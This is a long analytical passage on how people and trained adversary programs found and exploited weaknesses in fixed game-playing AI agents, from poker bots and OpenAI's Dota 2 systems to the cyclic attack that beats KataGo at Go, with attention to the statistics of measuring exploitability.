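Timbers and colleagues faced a more serious version of the problem in Go. Their targets were agents built like AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself. The agents used 800 *visits*, meaning they searched 800 positions before each move. Exploiters trained directly against two versions of the agent won about 20% and 40% of their games. The researchers then started the exploiter against an agent with a single visit and raised the number in steps to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. With this curriculum, the exploiter won around 90%. The early opponents were weak enough for it to win sometimes, which gave it something to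 improve on.

### Carrying it out

A long line of moves is harder for a person to carry out than "always throw paper". Someone who gets each move right 95% of the time completes a ten-move line in 60% of games and a fifty-move line in only 8%. These mistakes reduce the average gain per game, so the opponent needs more games to confirm that the exploit works.

The agent's random choices and the deal of the cards can also lead to unexpected situations, so an opponent may need replies for many that never came up in practice games. A program can store those replies and repeat them without error. A weakness that only a program can use may be of very little use to human opponents, even if someone publishes it.

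### Playing, reading records and querying a copy

An opponent who can only play the agent has to wait for the right situation to come up, and takes a loss at the game's stakes whenever an experiment fails. In a large game, the exact situation may never come up again. The opponent also sees what the agent did, but not how likely it was to do something else.

An opponent can study other people's game records without losing any games, and the records may cover far more games than one person could play. But they contain only the lines that somebody tried. If nobody has played the ten-move sequence, a million records will not reveal it, and the reader can't ask the agent what it would have done. Records are better at revealing habits in common situations. For instance, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3, playing against a strong poker program, answered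 an opening raise with another raise only when it held the very best hands. A reader of those hands could try folding more often when the model re-raises.

A private copy of the agent removes most of these limits. The opponent can set up any position and query the copy as often as they like. A thousand queries are enough to estimate a 40% probability to within about three percentage points. Timbers and colleagues designed their method for an opponent who can read the agent's probabilities directly, but they note that repeated queries, or a second network trained to imitate the agent, can be used instead. An opponent who fully controls a copy can also weaken it, as the Go curriculum required. Timbers and colleagues suggest that developers may reasonably care less about worst-case weaknesses when opponents have too little access to probe for them.

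An opponent who knows the agent's probabilities also needs fewer games to confirm a weakness. AIVAT, a method by Burch and colleagues, corrects the result of each hand for luck. For every card dealt and every random choice the agent made, it estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the average of the possible outcomes, and subtracts that difference from the result. It also averages over the other private cards the agent could have held while acting as it did. The corrections average to zero, so they reduce the noise without favouring either side.

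In their no-limit simulation, this lowered the standard deviation from 13 big blinds per hand to about 4, so a tenth as many hands were needed. Correcting only for the luck of the cards, which requires no knowledge of the agent, saved about a third of the hands. Someone working from published records can usually make only this second correction. Kim and Sandholm were limited to it when they analyzed the released hands of Pluribus, a six-player poker program, because the records don't include its action probabilities.

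Provost and colleagues run a service that lets anyone play against a nearly unexploitable no-limit agent. Players never see the agent's probabilities, but the service applies AIVAT and reports the corrected score. In tests of 5,000 hands per model, running a language model cost between $3 and $1,915 and took between 3 and 636 hours. They estimate that each corrected hand is worth ten ordinary ones. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates about thirty for the same service, which would make 5,000 corrected hands equivalent to 150,000 ordinary ones. Playing 150,000 ordinary hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model. Even with the correction, the most precise result for a language model had a standard deviation of 30 mbb/game, so a 5,000-hand test would usually miss a leak smaller than about 50 mbb/game.

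### Dividing the work among many players

One person needs 850 hours to find a leak of 100 mbb/game, or about ten weeks at twelve hours a day. If a hundred people pool their results, they need the same total number of hands, but each plays for only eight and a half hours, so they can finish in a day.

Organisers of matches against poker programs have for years had several people play in parallel. Four professionals played Claudico, an earlier no-limit program, for 80,000 hands in seven days and won more than 90 mbb/game. Burch and colleagues describe even that result as on the edge of statistical significance. Kim and Sandholm report that the later match against Libratus also used four professionals in parallel and lasted 20 days.

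A group can divide up the search too. A thousand players would need about 59 games each to make the 59,049 random attempts in the ten-move example, and one success is enough if the finder tells the others. But if a thousand players each test their own idea against an agent with no weakness, about fifty of the ideas will pass the 95% test by luck. If only those fifty players posted their results, the agent would appear to have many weaknesses. Other players can catch these false alarms by testing each announced line in new games. Two or three of the fifty would survive that second round, and a third would probably remove those.

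Kim and Sandholm show that reusing data can give badly misleading results. They tuned the luck correction on the same 10,000 published hands from the Pluribus experiment that they then applied it to, making the results as steady as possible. All fourteen players then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible in a game where one player's winnings are another's losses. They advise choosing the correction before looking at the data. An exploit likewise needs to be tested on games other than the ones used to find it.

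### Training an opponent to measure exploitability

A developer who can't calculate the best response to a fixed policy can train a program to approximate it, then measure how much that program wins against the policy. A true best response would win at least as much on average, so the result is a *lower bound* on exploitability, within the margin of error due to luck.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) examines how many games an opponent needs to find a weakness in Solly, an agent that plays a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, and each must raise the last bid or challenge it. Once everyone challenges a bid, the bidder may raise it once more. If the final bid is correct, the bidder collects one unit from each other player. Otherwise, the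 bidder pays each of them one unit.

Solly learned through self-play and does not adapt during games. Dewey and colleagues froze it at different points in its training and trained a separate exploiter against each version for each seat. The exploiters were small neural networks that learned to predict the payoff of each action, and each trained for a million steps. In the three-player game, one exploiter faced two copies of Solly. The researchers tested the exploiter every 5,000 steps over 1,000 rounds and averaged the results of the last ten tests.

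The exploiters won about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training. Against much later versions they won about 0.25, with no material difference between the seats. Solly had become harder for this kind of exploiter to beat, though a better one might win more than 0.25. Dewey and colleagues made the network's layers four times as large to test whether it was too small, and the score did not rise. Network size is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the larger network learned by the same method and could have missed the same things.

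The two-player results show that a match against people can be too short to reveal a weakness. Over 1,000 hands, the exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Five elite human players won 4 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 10, but they played only 20 hands each. Each hand wins or loses one unit, so an advantage of 0.12 units per hand takes about 190 hands to confirm. Even if all five players had known the exploiter's strategy from the start, their 100 hands would probably have been too few to show that advantage.

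### Why a failed search proves little

Slumbot is a strong no-limit poker program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. Results against it show how much a lower bound can depend on the method used to search for weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared their trained exploiter's results with earlier ones from *local best response*. That method uses the agent's probabilities to work out which cards the agent may hold, looks a short way ahead, and estimates the rest with a simple rule. All the results are for the 2016 version of Slumbot, although the trained exploiter played a reconstruction of it.

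| Exploiter | Won from Slumbot (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Local best response, fold and call only | 522 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes | 763 |
| Trained exploiter, four actions | 1,259 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes, no betting in the first two rounds | 3,763 |
| Local best response, four actions, no betting in the first two rounds | 4,020 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game. The first row alone shows only that Slumbot lost at least 522 mbb/game, but another search won almost eight times as much. In the fourth row, the exploiter did far better when it was not allowed to bet early. A perfect searcher could never gain from that restriction, since it could have chosen not to bet anyway, so the unrestricted search must have missed wins that were open to it. Slumbot was not unusually weak. Moravčík and colleagues report that local best response beat four competition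 programs by more than 3,000 mbb/game each.

A search for weaknesses can even lose to the policy it is testing. In another no-limit test, local best response lost 867 mbb/game to a fixed policy when using one set of bet sizes and beat the same policy by 46 mbb/game when using another. The loss gives no information about the policy's exploitability, which can't be below zero.

The first Go results have the same defect. An exploiter that wins 20% or 40% of its games loses on average, so neither figure shows that the agent has a weakness. The figures also can't show which of the two versions is more exploitable, although Timbers and colleagues interpret them that way. The 90% result shows a large weakness, and it came from the same general method with a better training schedule.

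A failed search for a weakness is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Researchers can check this by testing the search on policies whose exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues did this in seven small games, against rough approximations of an equilibrium, and their exploiter won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would have won. That is strong evidence that the method works in games of that size. In Go, nobody can calculate what an exact best response would win. Without the curriculum, the same method lost most of its Go games to agents that it could later beat nine times in ten.

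## What people achieved against fixed agents in repeated play

A trained exploiter may play a million games before it finds a weakness. People play far fewer, but they can form a theory about why an agent behaves as it does, test it, and tell other players what they found. Since 2003, several developers have let people try this against strong programs. Some players had a few hours and others two months, and in one trial players didn't know which opponent was the program, so the scores should be read with these conditions in mind.

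### PsOpti against "thecount"

PsOpti, a program from the University of Alberta, approximated an equilibrium strategy for two-player limit hold'em twelve years before Cepheus. Its developers could not yet solve the full game, so they sorted each player's possible hands into six or seven groups per betting round and solved a smaller game in which all hands in a group counted as the same. The solution was a table of probabilities for folding, calling and raising. During play, PsOpti looked up its situation in the table and drew an action at random according to those probabilities. It kept no model of its opponents, so its policy was fixed.

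Gautam Rao, who played online as "thecount", had won more money than anyone else in the history of the oldest online poker room. He played 7,030 hands against PsOpti over several days. He saw only what any opponent sees, but he knew that the program would not adapt to him. His usual style was extremely aggressive, which works against most people because they fold under constant betting, but PsOpti would call to the end with as little as a jack or queen high. After 3,700 hands he was 200 big blinds behind, having lost 300 in one run of fewer than 400 hands. He stopped to reconsider his approach and came back playing less aggressively.

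| Stretch of the match | Rao's result (big blinds) | Average (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3,700 hands | −200 | −54 |
| Next 1,100 hands | +600 | +545 |
| Last 2,230 hands | about −60 | about −30 |
| Whole match | about +340 | +48 |

Some of Rao's improvement after the break probably came from learning. But he took the break because he was losing, and results tend to improve after a low point even if nothing has changed. He also made his whole gain in the first 1,100 hands after the break and roughly broke even after that. The developers put the standard deviation at about 6 big blinds per hand, so luck alone would move the total over 7,030 hands by about 500 big blinds, which is more than his final lead. They did not regard the win as statistically conclusive.

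Rao's method is more informative than his score. Because PsOpti would never exploit a predictable opponent, he could test it methodically, repeating the same probe as often as he liked.

Knowing how the program worked may have helped too. One of its developers, a poker master, won 228 mbb/game from it over 2,872 hands, about two standard errors above zero. Against a sister version he won 17 mbb/game over his first 1,147 hands and 170 over the next 2,880, though luck could explain the rise. The developers estimated that a master could eventually win 200 mbb/game or more. By the formula given earlier, confirming an advantage that large would take about 2,400 hands.

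Most people who played PsOpti on its public website did much worse than this. All its human opponents together, including Rao and the developer, lost 57 mbb/game over 46,479 hands. One experienced player who lost a 1,000-hand match decided that the program had figured him out, although it had no way to do so. The developers thought that the random mixing in PsOpti's play made its weaknesses hard to learn without some understanding of the design.

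### The 2017 Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, each player controls a hero. Each base also sends out waves of computer-controlled soldiers, called *creeps*, which walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Towers defend the route. The full game is five against five, but there is also a one-on-one version, won by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

OpenAI trained a bot for the one-on-one version of Dota 2, mostly through self-play. In August 2017 it beat several top professionals at The International, the game's main annual tournament. Sumail, the leading one-on-one player, lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a public trial at the same event, in which people played more than 1,000 games and tried to beat the bot by any means they liked. OpenAI was updating the bot between its professional matches that week, and does not say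 whether everyone in the public trial faced the same version. OpenAI explains how people beat the bot but does not give the number of games they won.

In one method, *creep pulling*, the player walks behind the bot's outer towers to the place where its creeps appear and gets them to give chase. After several waves, dozens of creeps are following the player around the map instead of holding back the player's own creeps. The player's creeps then gradually wear down the bot's tower, without the player having to fight the bot.

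Another method was to start with two cheap items, an *orb of venom* and a *wind lace*. The orb slows enemies the player hits, and the lace makes the player walk faster. With both, the player can chase down the bot at the start of the game, when neither hero has any other advantage in speed. The player gets an early kill, which makes the second one easier to get.

The third method took much more skill. The hero's *raze* spell damages a patch of ground at a set distance in front of it. A player who landed three to five razes in quick succession could kill the bot before either hero had grown stronger. Several people rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed this. According to OpenAI, 58% of players are rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

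Creep pulling and the two items depend mainly on knowing the trick, so one player could explain them to the next in a sentence. They also show that an agent can have a serious weakness and still beat the best players in the world. Sumail had played good Dota against the bot, which is what it had trained for. According to OpenAI, the bot became confused in situations very different from those it had seen. The copies of itself that it trained against would hardly ever have led dozens of creeps away.

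### Capture the Flag on one map and on many

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A program generated a new map for each training game. In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, on maps new to everyone, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

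The researchers then ran a separate study to test whether people could learn to beat the agents. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other throughout, played against a fixed pair of agents on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. In their early games, the testers studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes. They then coordinated their flag captures to avoid those routes. After six hours of practice, they were winning consistently.

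In the second part of the study, the researchers generated a new map for each game, and the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. Four wins and one draw in 16 games would give these percentages, so they may rest on very few games. The researchers report only this result in the main text, and say it came after twelve hours of practice. The wins on the fixed map are in the supplement, so someone who reads only the main text would think the agents were much harder to exploit than they were.

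The agents' policy was the same in both parts. The testers had learned where the agents go on one particular map, and that knowledge was useless on a new map. They would have needed a weakness that appears on every map, and they did not find one in the time they had. Opponents therefore learn less that they can exploit in a frozen agent when the game varies. The owner of a game server could vary the game to slow down opponents without changing the agent, although this would not help with a weakness like the 2017 bot's response to creep pulling.

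### OpenAI Five Arena

By 2019 OpenAI had an agent for the five-against-five game, OpenAI Five, which could play 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. On 13 April it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Five days later OpenAI opened it to the public in an event called the Arena. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2019), the company said it wanted to find out how far Five is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". It said it had expected clever strategies to beat the one-on-one bot but did not know whether they would beat Five.

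Statements from OpenAI's staff indicate that the weights stayed fixed. The team answered questions on Reddit during the weekend, and a member with the username nadipity passed on a colleague's reply that Five was not learning from Arena games, because the team had exported a "frozen model" a few days earlier. Another copy went on training against itself, which explains why Berner and colleagues date the end of the training run to 22 April, the day after the Arena closed. The colleague added that the team "probably" would not bring in the newer copy, since the gain would be too small to justify the technical risk. That wording leaves a little doubt, but WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that everyone played the same version, and that teams repeated whatever had worked best for them. On Reddit, nadipity also listed learning from game to game among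 the advantages humans had over the bots.

The Arena was open for 78 hours, from Thursday evening to midnight on Sunday. In that time 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, or just over two games per team. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, people spent an average of two and a half hours playing Five, and one person spent nearly 30. Nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the network to query, so teams had to learn from their own games, other people's streams, and what players wrote online. ONE Esports describes Reddit threads and Discord servers devoted to finding Five's weaknesses.

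#### The results

Five won its first 459 games. It first lost after six hours and nine minutes, to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Over the weekend, it lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The evidence that the public improved over the weekend is weak. WIN.gg reports that three teams had beaten Five after the first 1,000 games. If each had won once, Five lost 0.3% of the first 1,000 games and 0.6% of the rest. But if the 42 losses had been spread at random over the weekend, three or fewer would have fallen in the first 1,000 games about one time in six. One team also accounted for ten of the losses.

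Five's official win rate was 99.4%, or 7,215 wins in 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues explain in a footnote that this includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes as soon as hero selection had gone badly. Without those games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. Human teams therefore won about one in 98 of the games they finished, compared with one in 173 of all games. (GamesBeat mistakenly pairs the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate for all games.) Neither figure measures Five's strength exactly. Most teams that quit were probably losing, so excluding their games makes the humans look stronger than they were, but including them counts some wins in which the human team quit before the fighting started and so never tested Five.

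Very few teams won more than once. One team won ten games, and the other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three in a row, but that would require at least 44 human wins in total, not 42.

#### How one team won ten games

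A Dota 2 map has three lanes, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Five was strongest when its heroes fought as a group. Berner and colleagues say it relied heavily on large group battles, and the team with ten wins beat it by avoiding them.

Its players used a tactic called *split-pushing*, according to ONE Esports. They attacked along one lane at a time and avoided team fights. They also killed Five's creeps before the creeps could reach their base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage without creeps, so the bots could reach the base and still be unable to break through. The players made themselves invisible to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and get away, because Five had not learned to deal with invisibility. Once they had exposed the Ancient, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for damaging buildings. Five was slow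 to react and did not defend it properly.

Self-play probably explains much of this. Five had trained only against itself and its earlier versions, which also tended to fight in groups, so it can't have had much practice against a team that avoided group fights. Other weaknesses came from scripted parts of the system, such as the one that bought items. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training" but thought Five could still learn to handle invisibility. Members of the OpenAI team also said on Reddit that Five was worse than they had expected at placing wards, items that let a team see parts of the map where it has no heroes.

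#### Was there an easy exploit?

Brockman said in a press statement about the weekend that the community had catalogued every weakness, but nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". According to GamesBeat, he added that this made OpenAI more confident in its ability to make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

The comparison with 2017 supports the first part. About 1,000 games against the one-on-one bot produced three kinds of exploit, two of which needed little skill. The Arena had seven times as many games, a much larger audience and players who were sharing ideas, but they found nothing comparable. Someone in OpenAI's Reddit thread mentioned split-pushing as a known weakness while the Arena was still open, yet only a handful of teams won repeatedly, which suggests that it was hard to carry out. The players who did beat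 Five were also unusually good, with an average rating of 6,500.

But the ten-win team clearly had a method that worked. ONE Esports describes its wins as a streak, and a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Almost everyone else lost to Five, so luck is not a plausible explanation. OpenAI had asked whether anyone could reliably beat Five, and at least one team seems to have done so.

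It is harder to say whether other teams could have learned the method, because the trial was so short. The reports don't give the dates of the ten wins. If most came on Sunday, other teams had only hours to watch the games, practise and try the method. Jaderberg and colleagues' testers needed six hours to work out two agents on one map, and the average Arena team played two games. OpenAI then retired Five from competition, so nobody found out what the same players could have done in a month.

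The Arena is therefore good evidence that Five had no weakness that an ordinary team could find and use within a few games. It gives little support to Brockman's larger claim about future systems, because that claim depends on what happens when opponents have plenty of time. In Go, people eventually won with a method that players had not found in years of public play.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

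DeepMind took the opposite approach with AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public European ladder against people who had agreed to take part. *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the announcement by the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, explains that DeepMind wanted to measure performance in matches where players used their usual mix of strategies. Several experimental versions played a small number of games each, and none learned from the results.

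Opponents lose most of their advantage against a frozen policy when it plays anonymously, because to learn from repeated play they need to know which of their games were against the same agent. A ladder player who lost to AlphaStar had no particular reason to study that game, could not ask for a rematch, and might meet a different version next time. Players could not usefully share what they had learned either, since none of them knew who had faced it.

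Even so, the disguise began to fail quite early. Scientific American reports that after 50 games some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. They watched the replays and saw actions that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind then took steps to keep the trial blind. Otherwise, players could have started collecting those accounts' games and looking for habits.

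AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races, according to DeepMind (2019). This is a fair measure of how well it played against people who were playing normally, but it shows very little about how AlphaStar would have done if the same people had known they were playing it and had been able to practise against it.

### Series against the strongest players

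Some developers have invited one expert, rather than the general public, to play a series of games. This gives someone skilled enough to exploit a weakness more chances to find it.

Obscuro is a program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see most of their opponent's pieces. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), its developers describe a 20-game match against the top-ranked player on the most popular website for the game. They scheduled ten games on each of two days so that the human could analyse the first ten overnight. Obscuro won 16–4. The total does not show the score for each day, but it limits how much the overnight analysis can have helped, because Obscuro would have won the second day 6–4 even if all four human wins came then.

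In other games, the agent can randomize its choices so that opponents learn less from studying the previous game. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move, and a program that always used the same arrangement would be at a serious disadvantage by the second game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a Stratego agent, Ataraxos, which draws its arrangement at random from a trained network. Seeing one arrangement therefore reveals little about the next, even if the network never changes. An opponent would need many games to learn which arrangements are common, and a match against one expert is probably too short for that.

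People had the longest exposure to a fixed agent in Generals.io, a two-player strategy game in which each side builds an army on a partly hidden map and tries to capture the other's base. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid ran an agent on the game's public ladder for two months without changing its network. The site keeps a public recording of every game. One of the agent's two accounts was called L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which looks like a list of training settings, so regular players could easily have guessed that they were playing an AI.

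The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Against human opponents with ratings of 100 or more, the strongest group, it won 69.6%. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with its time on the ladder. Two months was long enough for a simple exploit to spread through the community, and that would probably have lowered the agent's rank. Straka and colleagues warn that the ten standings are one continuous record, not ten separate tests. The standings also combine results against many opponents, so one player could have learned to beat the agent without it showing in them.

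The two highest-rated humans together played about a quarter of the agent's rated games. The agent beat one of them, shimatetsu, 32–18. The other, Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, won 67 games and lost 189. Mithraaaa won only 26% of the time despite having far more practice against one frozen policy than any Arena team could have had.

However, a total like this may not show a late improvement. Someone who won 40 of the first 200 games and 27 of the last 56 would also finish with 67 wins, though their win rate had risen from 20% to almost 50%. The replays are public, so anyone could put the games in order and check for this.

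## The Go weakness that public play missed and a trained adversary found

The Generals.io agent was public for two months. KataGo, the strongest publicly downloadable Go program, had been public for about three years when Wang and colleagues announced in 2022 that they had trained a program to beat it. As far as they know, nobody had used the program's methods against KataGo before. People have since learned one of those methods from the program's games and used it to beat KataGo.

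### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points (*eyes*) is permanently safe, because the opponent can fill only one at a time, and a stone placed in either would have no liberties of its own. When a large group doesn't have two eyes, its survival can depend on how many liberties it has, so a player needs to count them correctly.

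Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each side scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are *dead* (unable to avoid capture if play continued) and remove them. Two programs can't reach this agreement through discussion, so they need rules that settle the score automatically.

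### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play directly from those probabilities or use them to guide a search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, overtakes the best humans with a search of around 128 visits, and is far ahead of them at 4,096.

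The adversary used much the same learning method as KataGo, adapted to beat a single opponent. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from both sides' moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also searched differently. In self-play, a program that looks ahead can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies. Whenever the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it instead sampled a move from KataGo's network, so the adversary could plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo was likely to make. This model was accurate for KataGo without search but underestimated KataGo's strength with search. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of these positions, but that multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

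The adversary started with random weights, so it needed a curriculum like the one Timbers and colleagues used. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, which gave the researchers weaker opponents to use. The adversary began against an early network and moved on to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, it faced that network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

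### The passing trick

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. The adversary then passed. KataGo, whose network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, also passed, which ended the game.

Two human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead and given KataGo the win. The automatic rules remove only stones that could not survive even if the opponent never responded, so these stayed on the board. An empty area that borders both colours scores for neither side, so KataGo got no points for most of the space it appeared to control. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted an average win of 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

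This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But the attack depended on KataGo not looking ahead. KataGo lost only 15% of games when it searched with 8 visits per move, and it was no longer vulnerable with 32.

Some Go players objected that this was not a real weakness, because KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained on variants of these automatic rules and was set to play by them when it lost, with its options for human-style play switched off. The difference in scoring does help explain why the public never found the trick. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that people might have discovered it long before if it had worked under the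 rules they use.

The researchers then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. (The ban also created a smaller weakness. In some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is correct, and another adversary learned to set these up.)

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. With the easy win gone, it eventually found a much more serious weakness, which they call the *cyclic attack*. It usually goes like this:

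1. The adversary places a small group that looks as good as captured.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures the whole ring, which is large enough to decide the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo was searching 1,600 positions per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. A strong human would also have preferred its position. The adversary began surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

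The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the matches below.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The unpatched results show that the patch did not cause the weakness. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even 58% is a winning record. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

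These results also give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the game value averages zero when the players alternate colours. An opponent who wins 95.7% of games therefore gains about 0.91 per game, out of a possible 1.

Training this adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

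### Why more search did not save KataGo

More search helped KataGo avoid some mistakes. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary set traps that took more moves to complete. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came about eight moves after the decisive mistake, compared with about six in an earlier adversary's wins at 1,600. In all five positions the researchers tested from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

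KataGo's search uses its network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. If the network misjudges the ring in all of those positions, searching more of them can repeat the error.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has a theory of how that error arises. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means that in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with nearby points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and touches one more empty point itself, it passes a count of four to the west. This works for a group with ends, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again, so the ring appears to have far more liberties than it does.

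The best evidence for this is that breaking the ring removes the error. When Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to open the ring while leaving the tactical situation almost the same, many KataGo networks evaluated the new position completely differently. Wu is over 70% confident in the general explanation.

Wu also suggests why years of self-play did not correct the mistake. He estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. The faulty count gives the right answer in nearly all other games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated one.

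Later evidence counts against convolution alone as the cause. The researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a Go program they built on a vision transformer, which is not convolutional. The original cyclic attack works against that program too. The program also learned through self-play, so the rarity of rings in its training games could still explain the weakness.

### How a weak player can beat a superhuman program

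The adversary that beat KataGo is bad at Go. The researchers let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice himself, also beat it.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of circle. A player who always throws paper wins more rounds than they lose, on average, against the 40/30/30 player from the first section, but loses every round to someone who throws scissors. The adversary spends much of the game setting up a capture that KataGo, unusually, fails to defend against. A human would see it coming, and the adversary's other moves are too poor to win without it.

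Rating systems use one number to predict a player's results against everybody, an approach that relies on such circles being rare. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that circles become less common in games like Go as players get stronger. Their results show that this can hold among players who are all trying to play well, yet fail when somebody trains against one particular player. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average", which is all a rating measures, but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

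The test against humans was slightly unfair to the adversary because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much. Against KataGo, the adversary's results stopped improving when it searched beyond 600 visits.

### From the program to people

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied records of the adversary's games until he could carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. He then won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone unconnected with the research and the strongest bot available there at the time. Fifteen games is a small sample, and a player with a true win rate of 70% could occasionally do as well, but even a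 top professional would normally expect to lose to a program this strong.

Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine *handicap stones*, which are extra stones placed on the board before the first move. A professional given nine would win practically every game against any opponent. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

The cyclic attack is long, but one mistake need not ruin it. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's wall around the ring had numerous gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its stones by using one of them, but it didn't. Pelrine had learned a general plan, so he could adapt it when the bot played something new. The plan still takes skill, because the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

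Players on an online Go forum ran into exactly this difficulty. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, one of them looked at the published games and reduced the attack to a short instruction: surround KataGo's ring from inside and outside. Another player experimented and captured a large group from a KataGo bot, but lost the game because they had fallen too far behind elsewhere. Someone else then posted a win against a bot limited to 50 playouts per move. (That is less search than Wang and colleagues think KataGo needs to surpass the best humans, so this win is less impressive than Pelrine's.)

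### The same weakness in other programs

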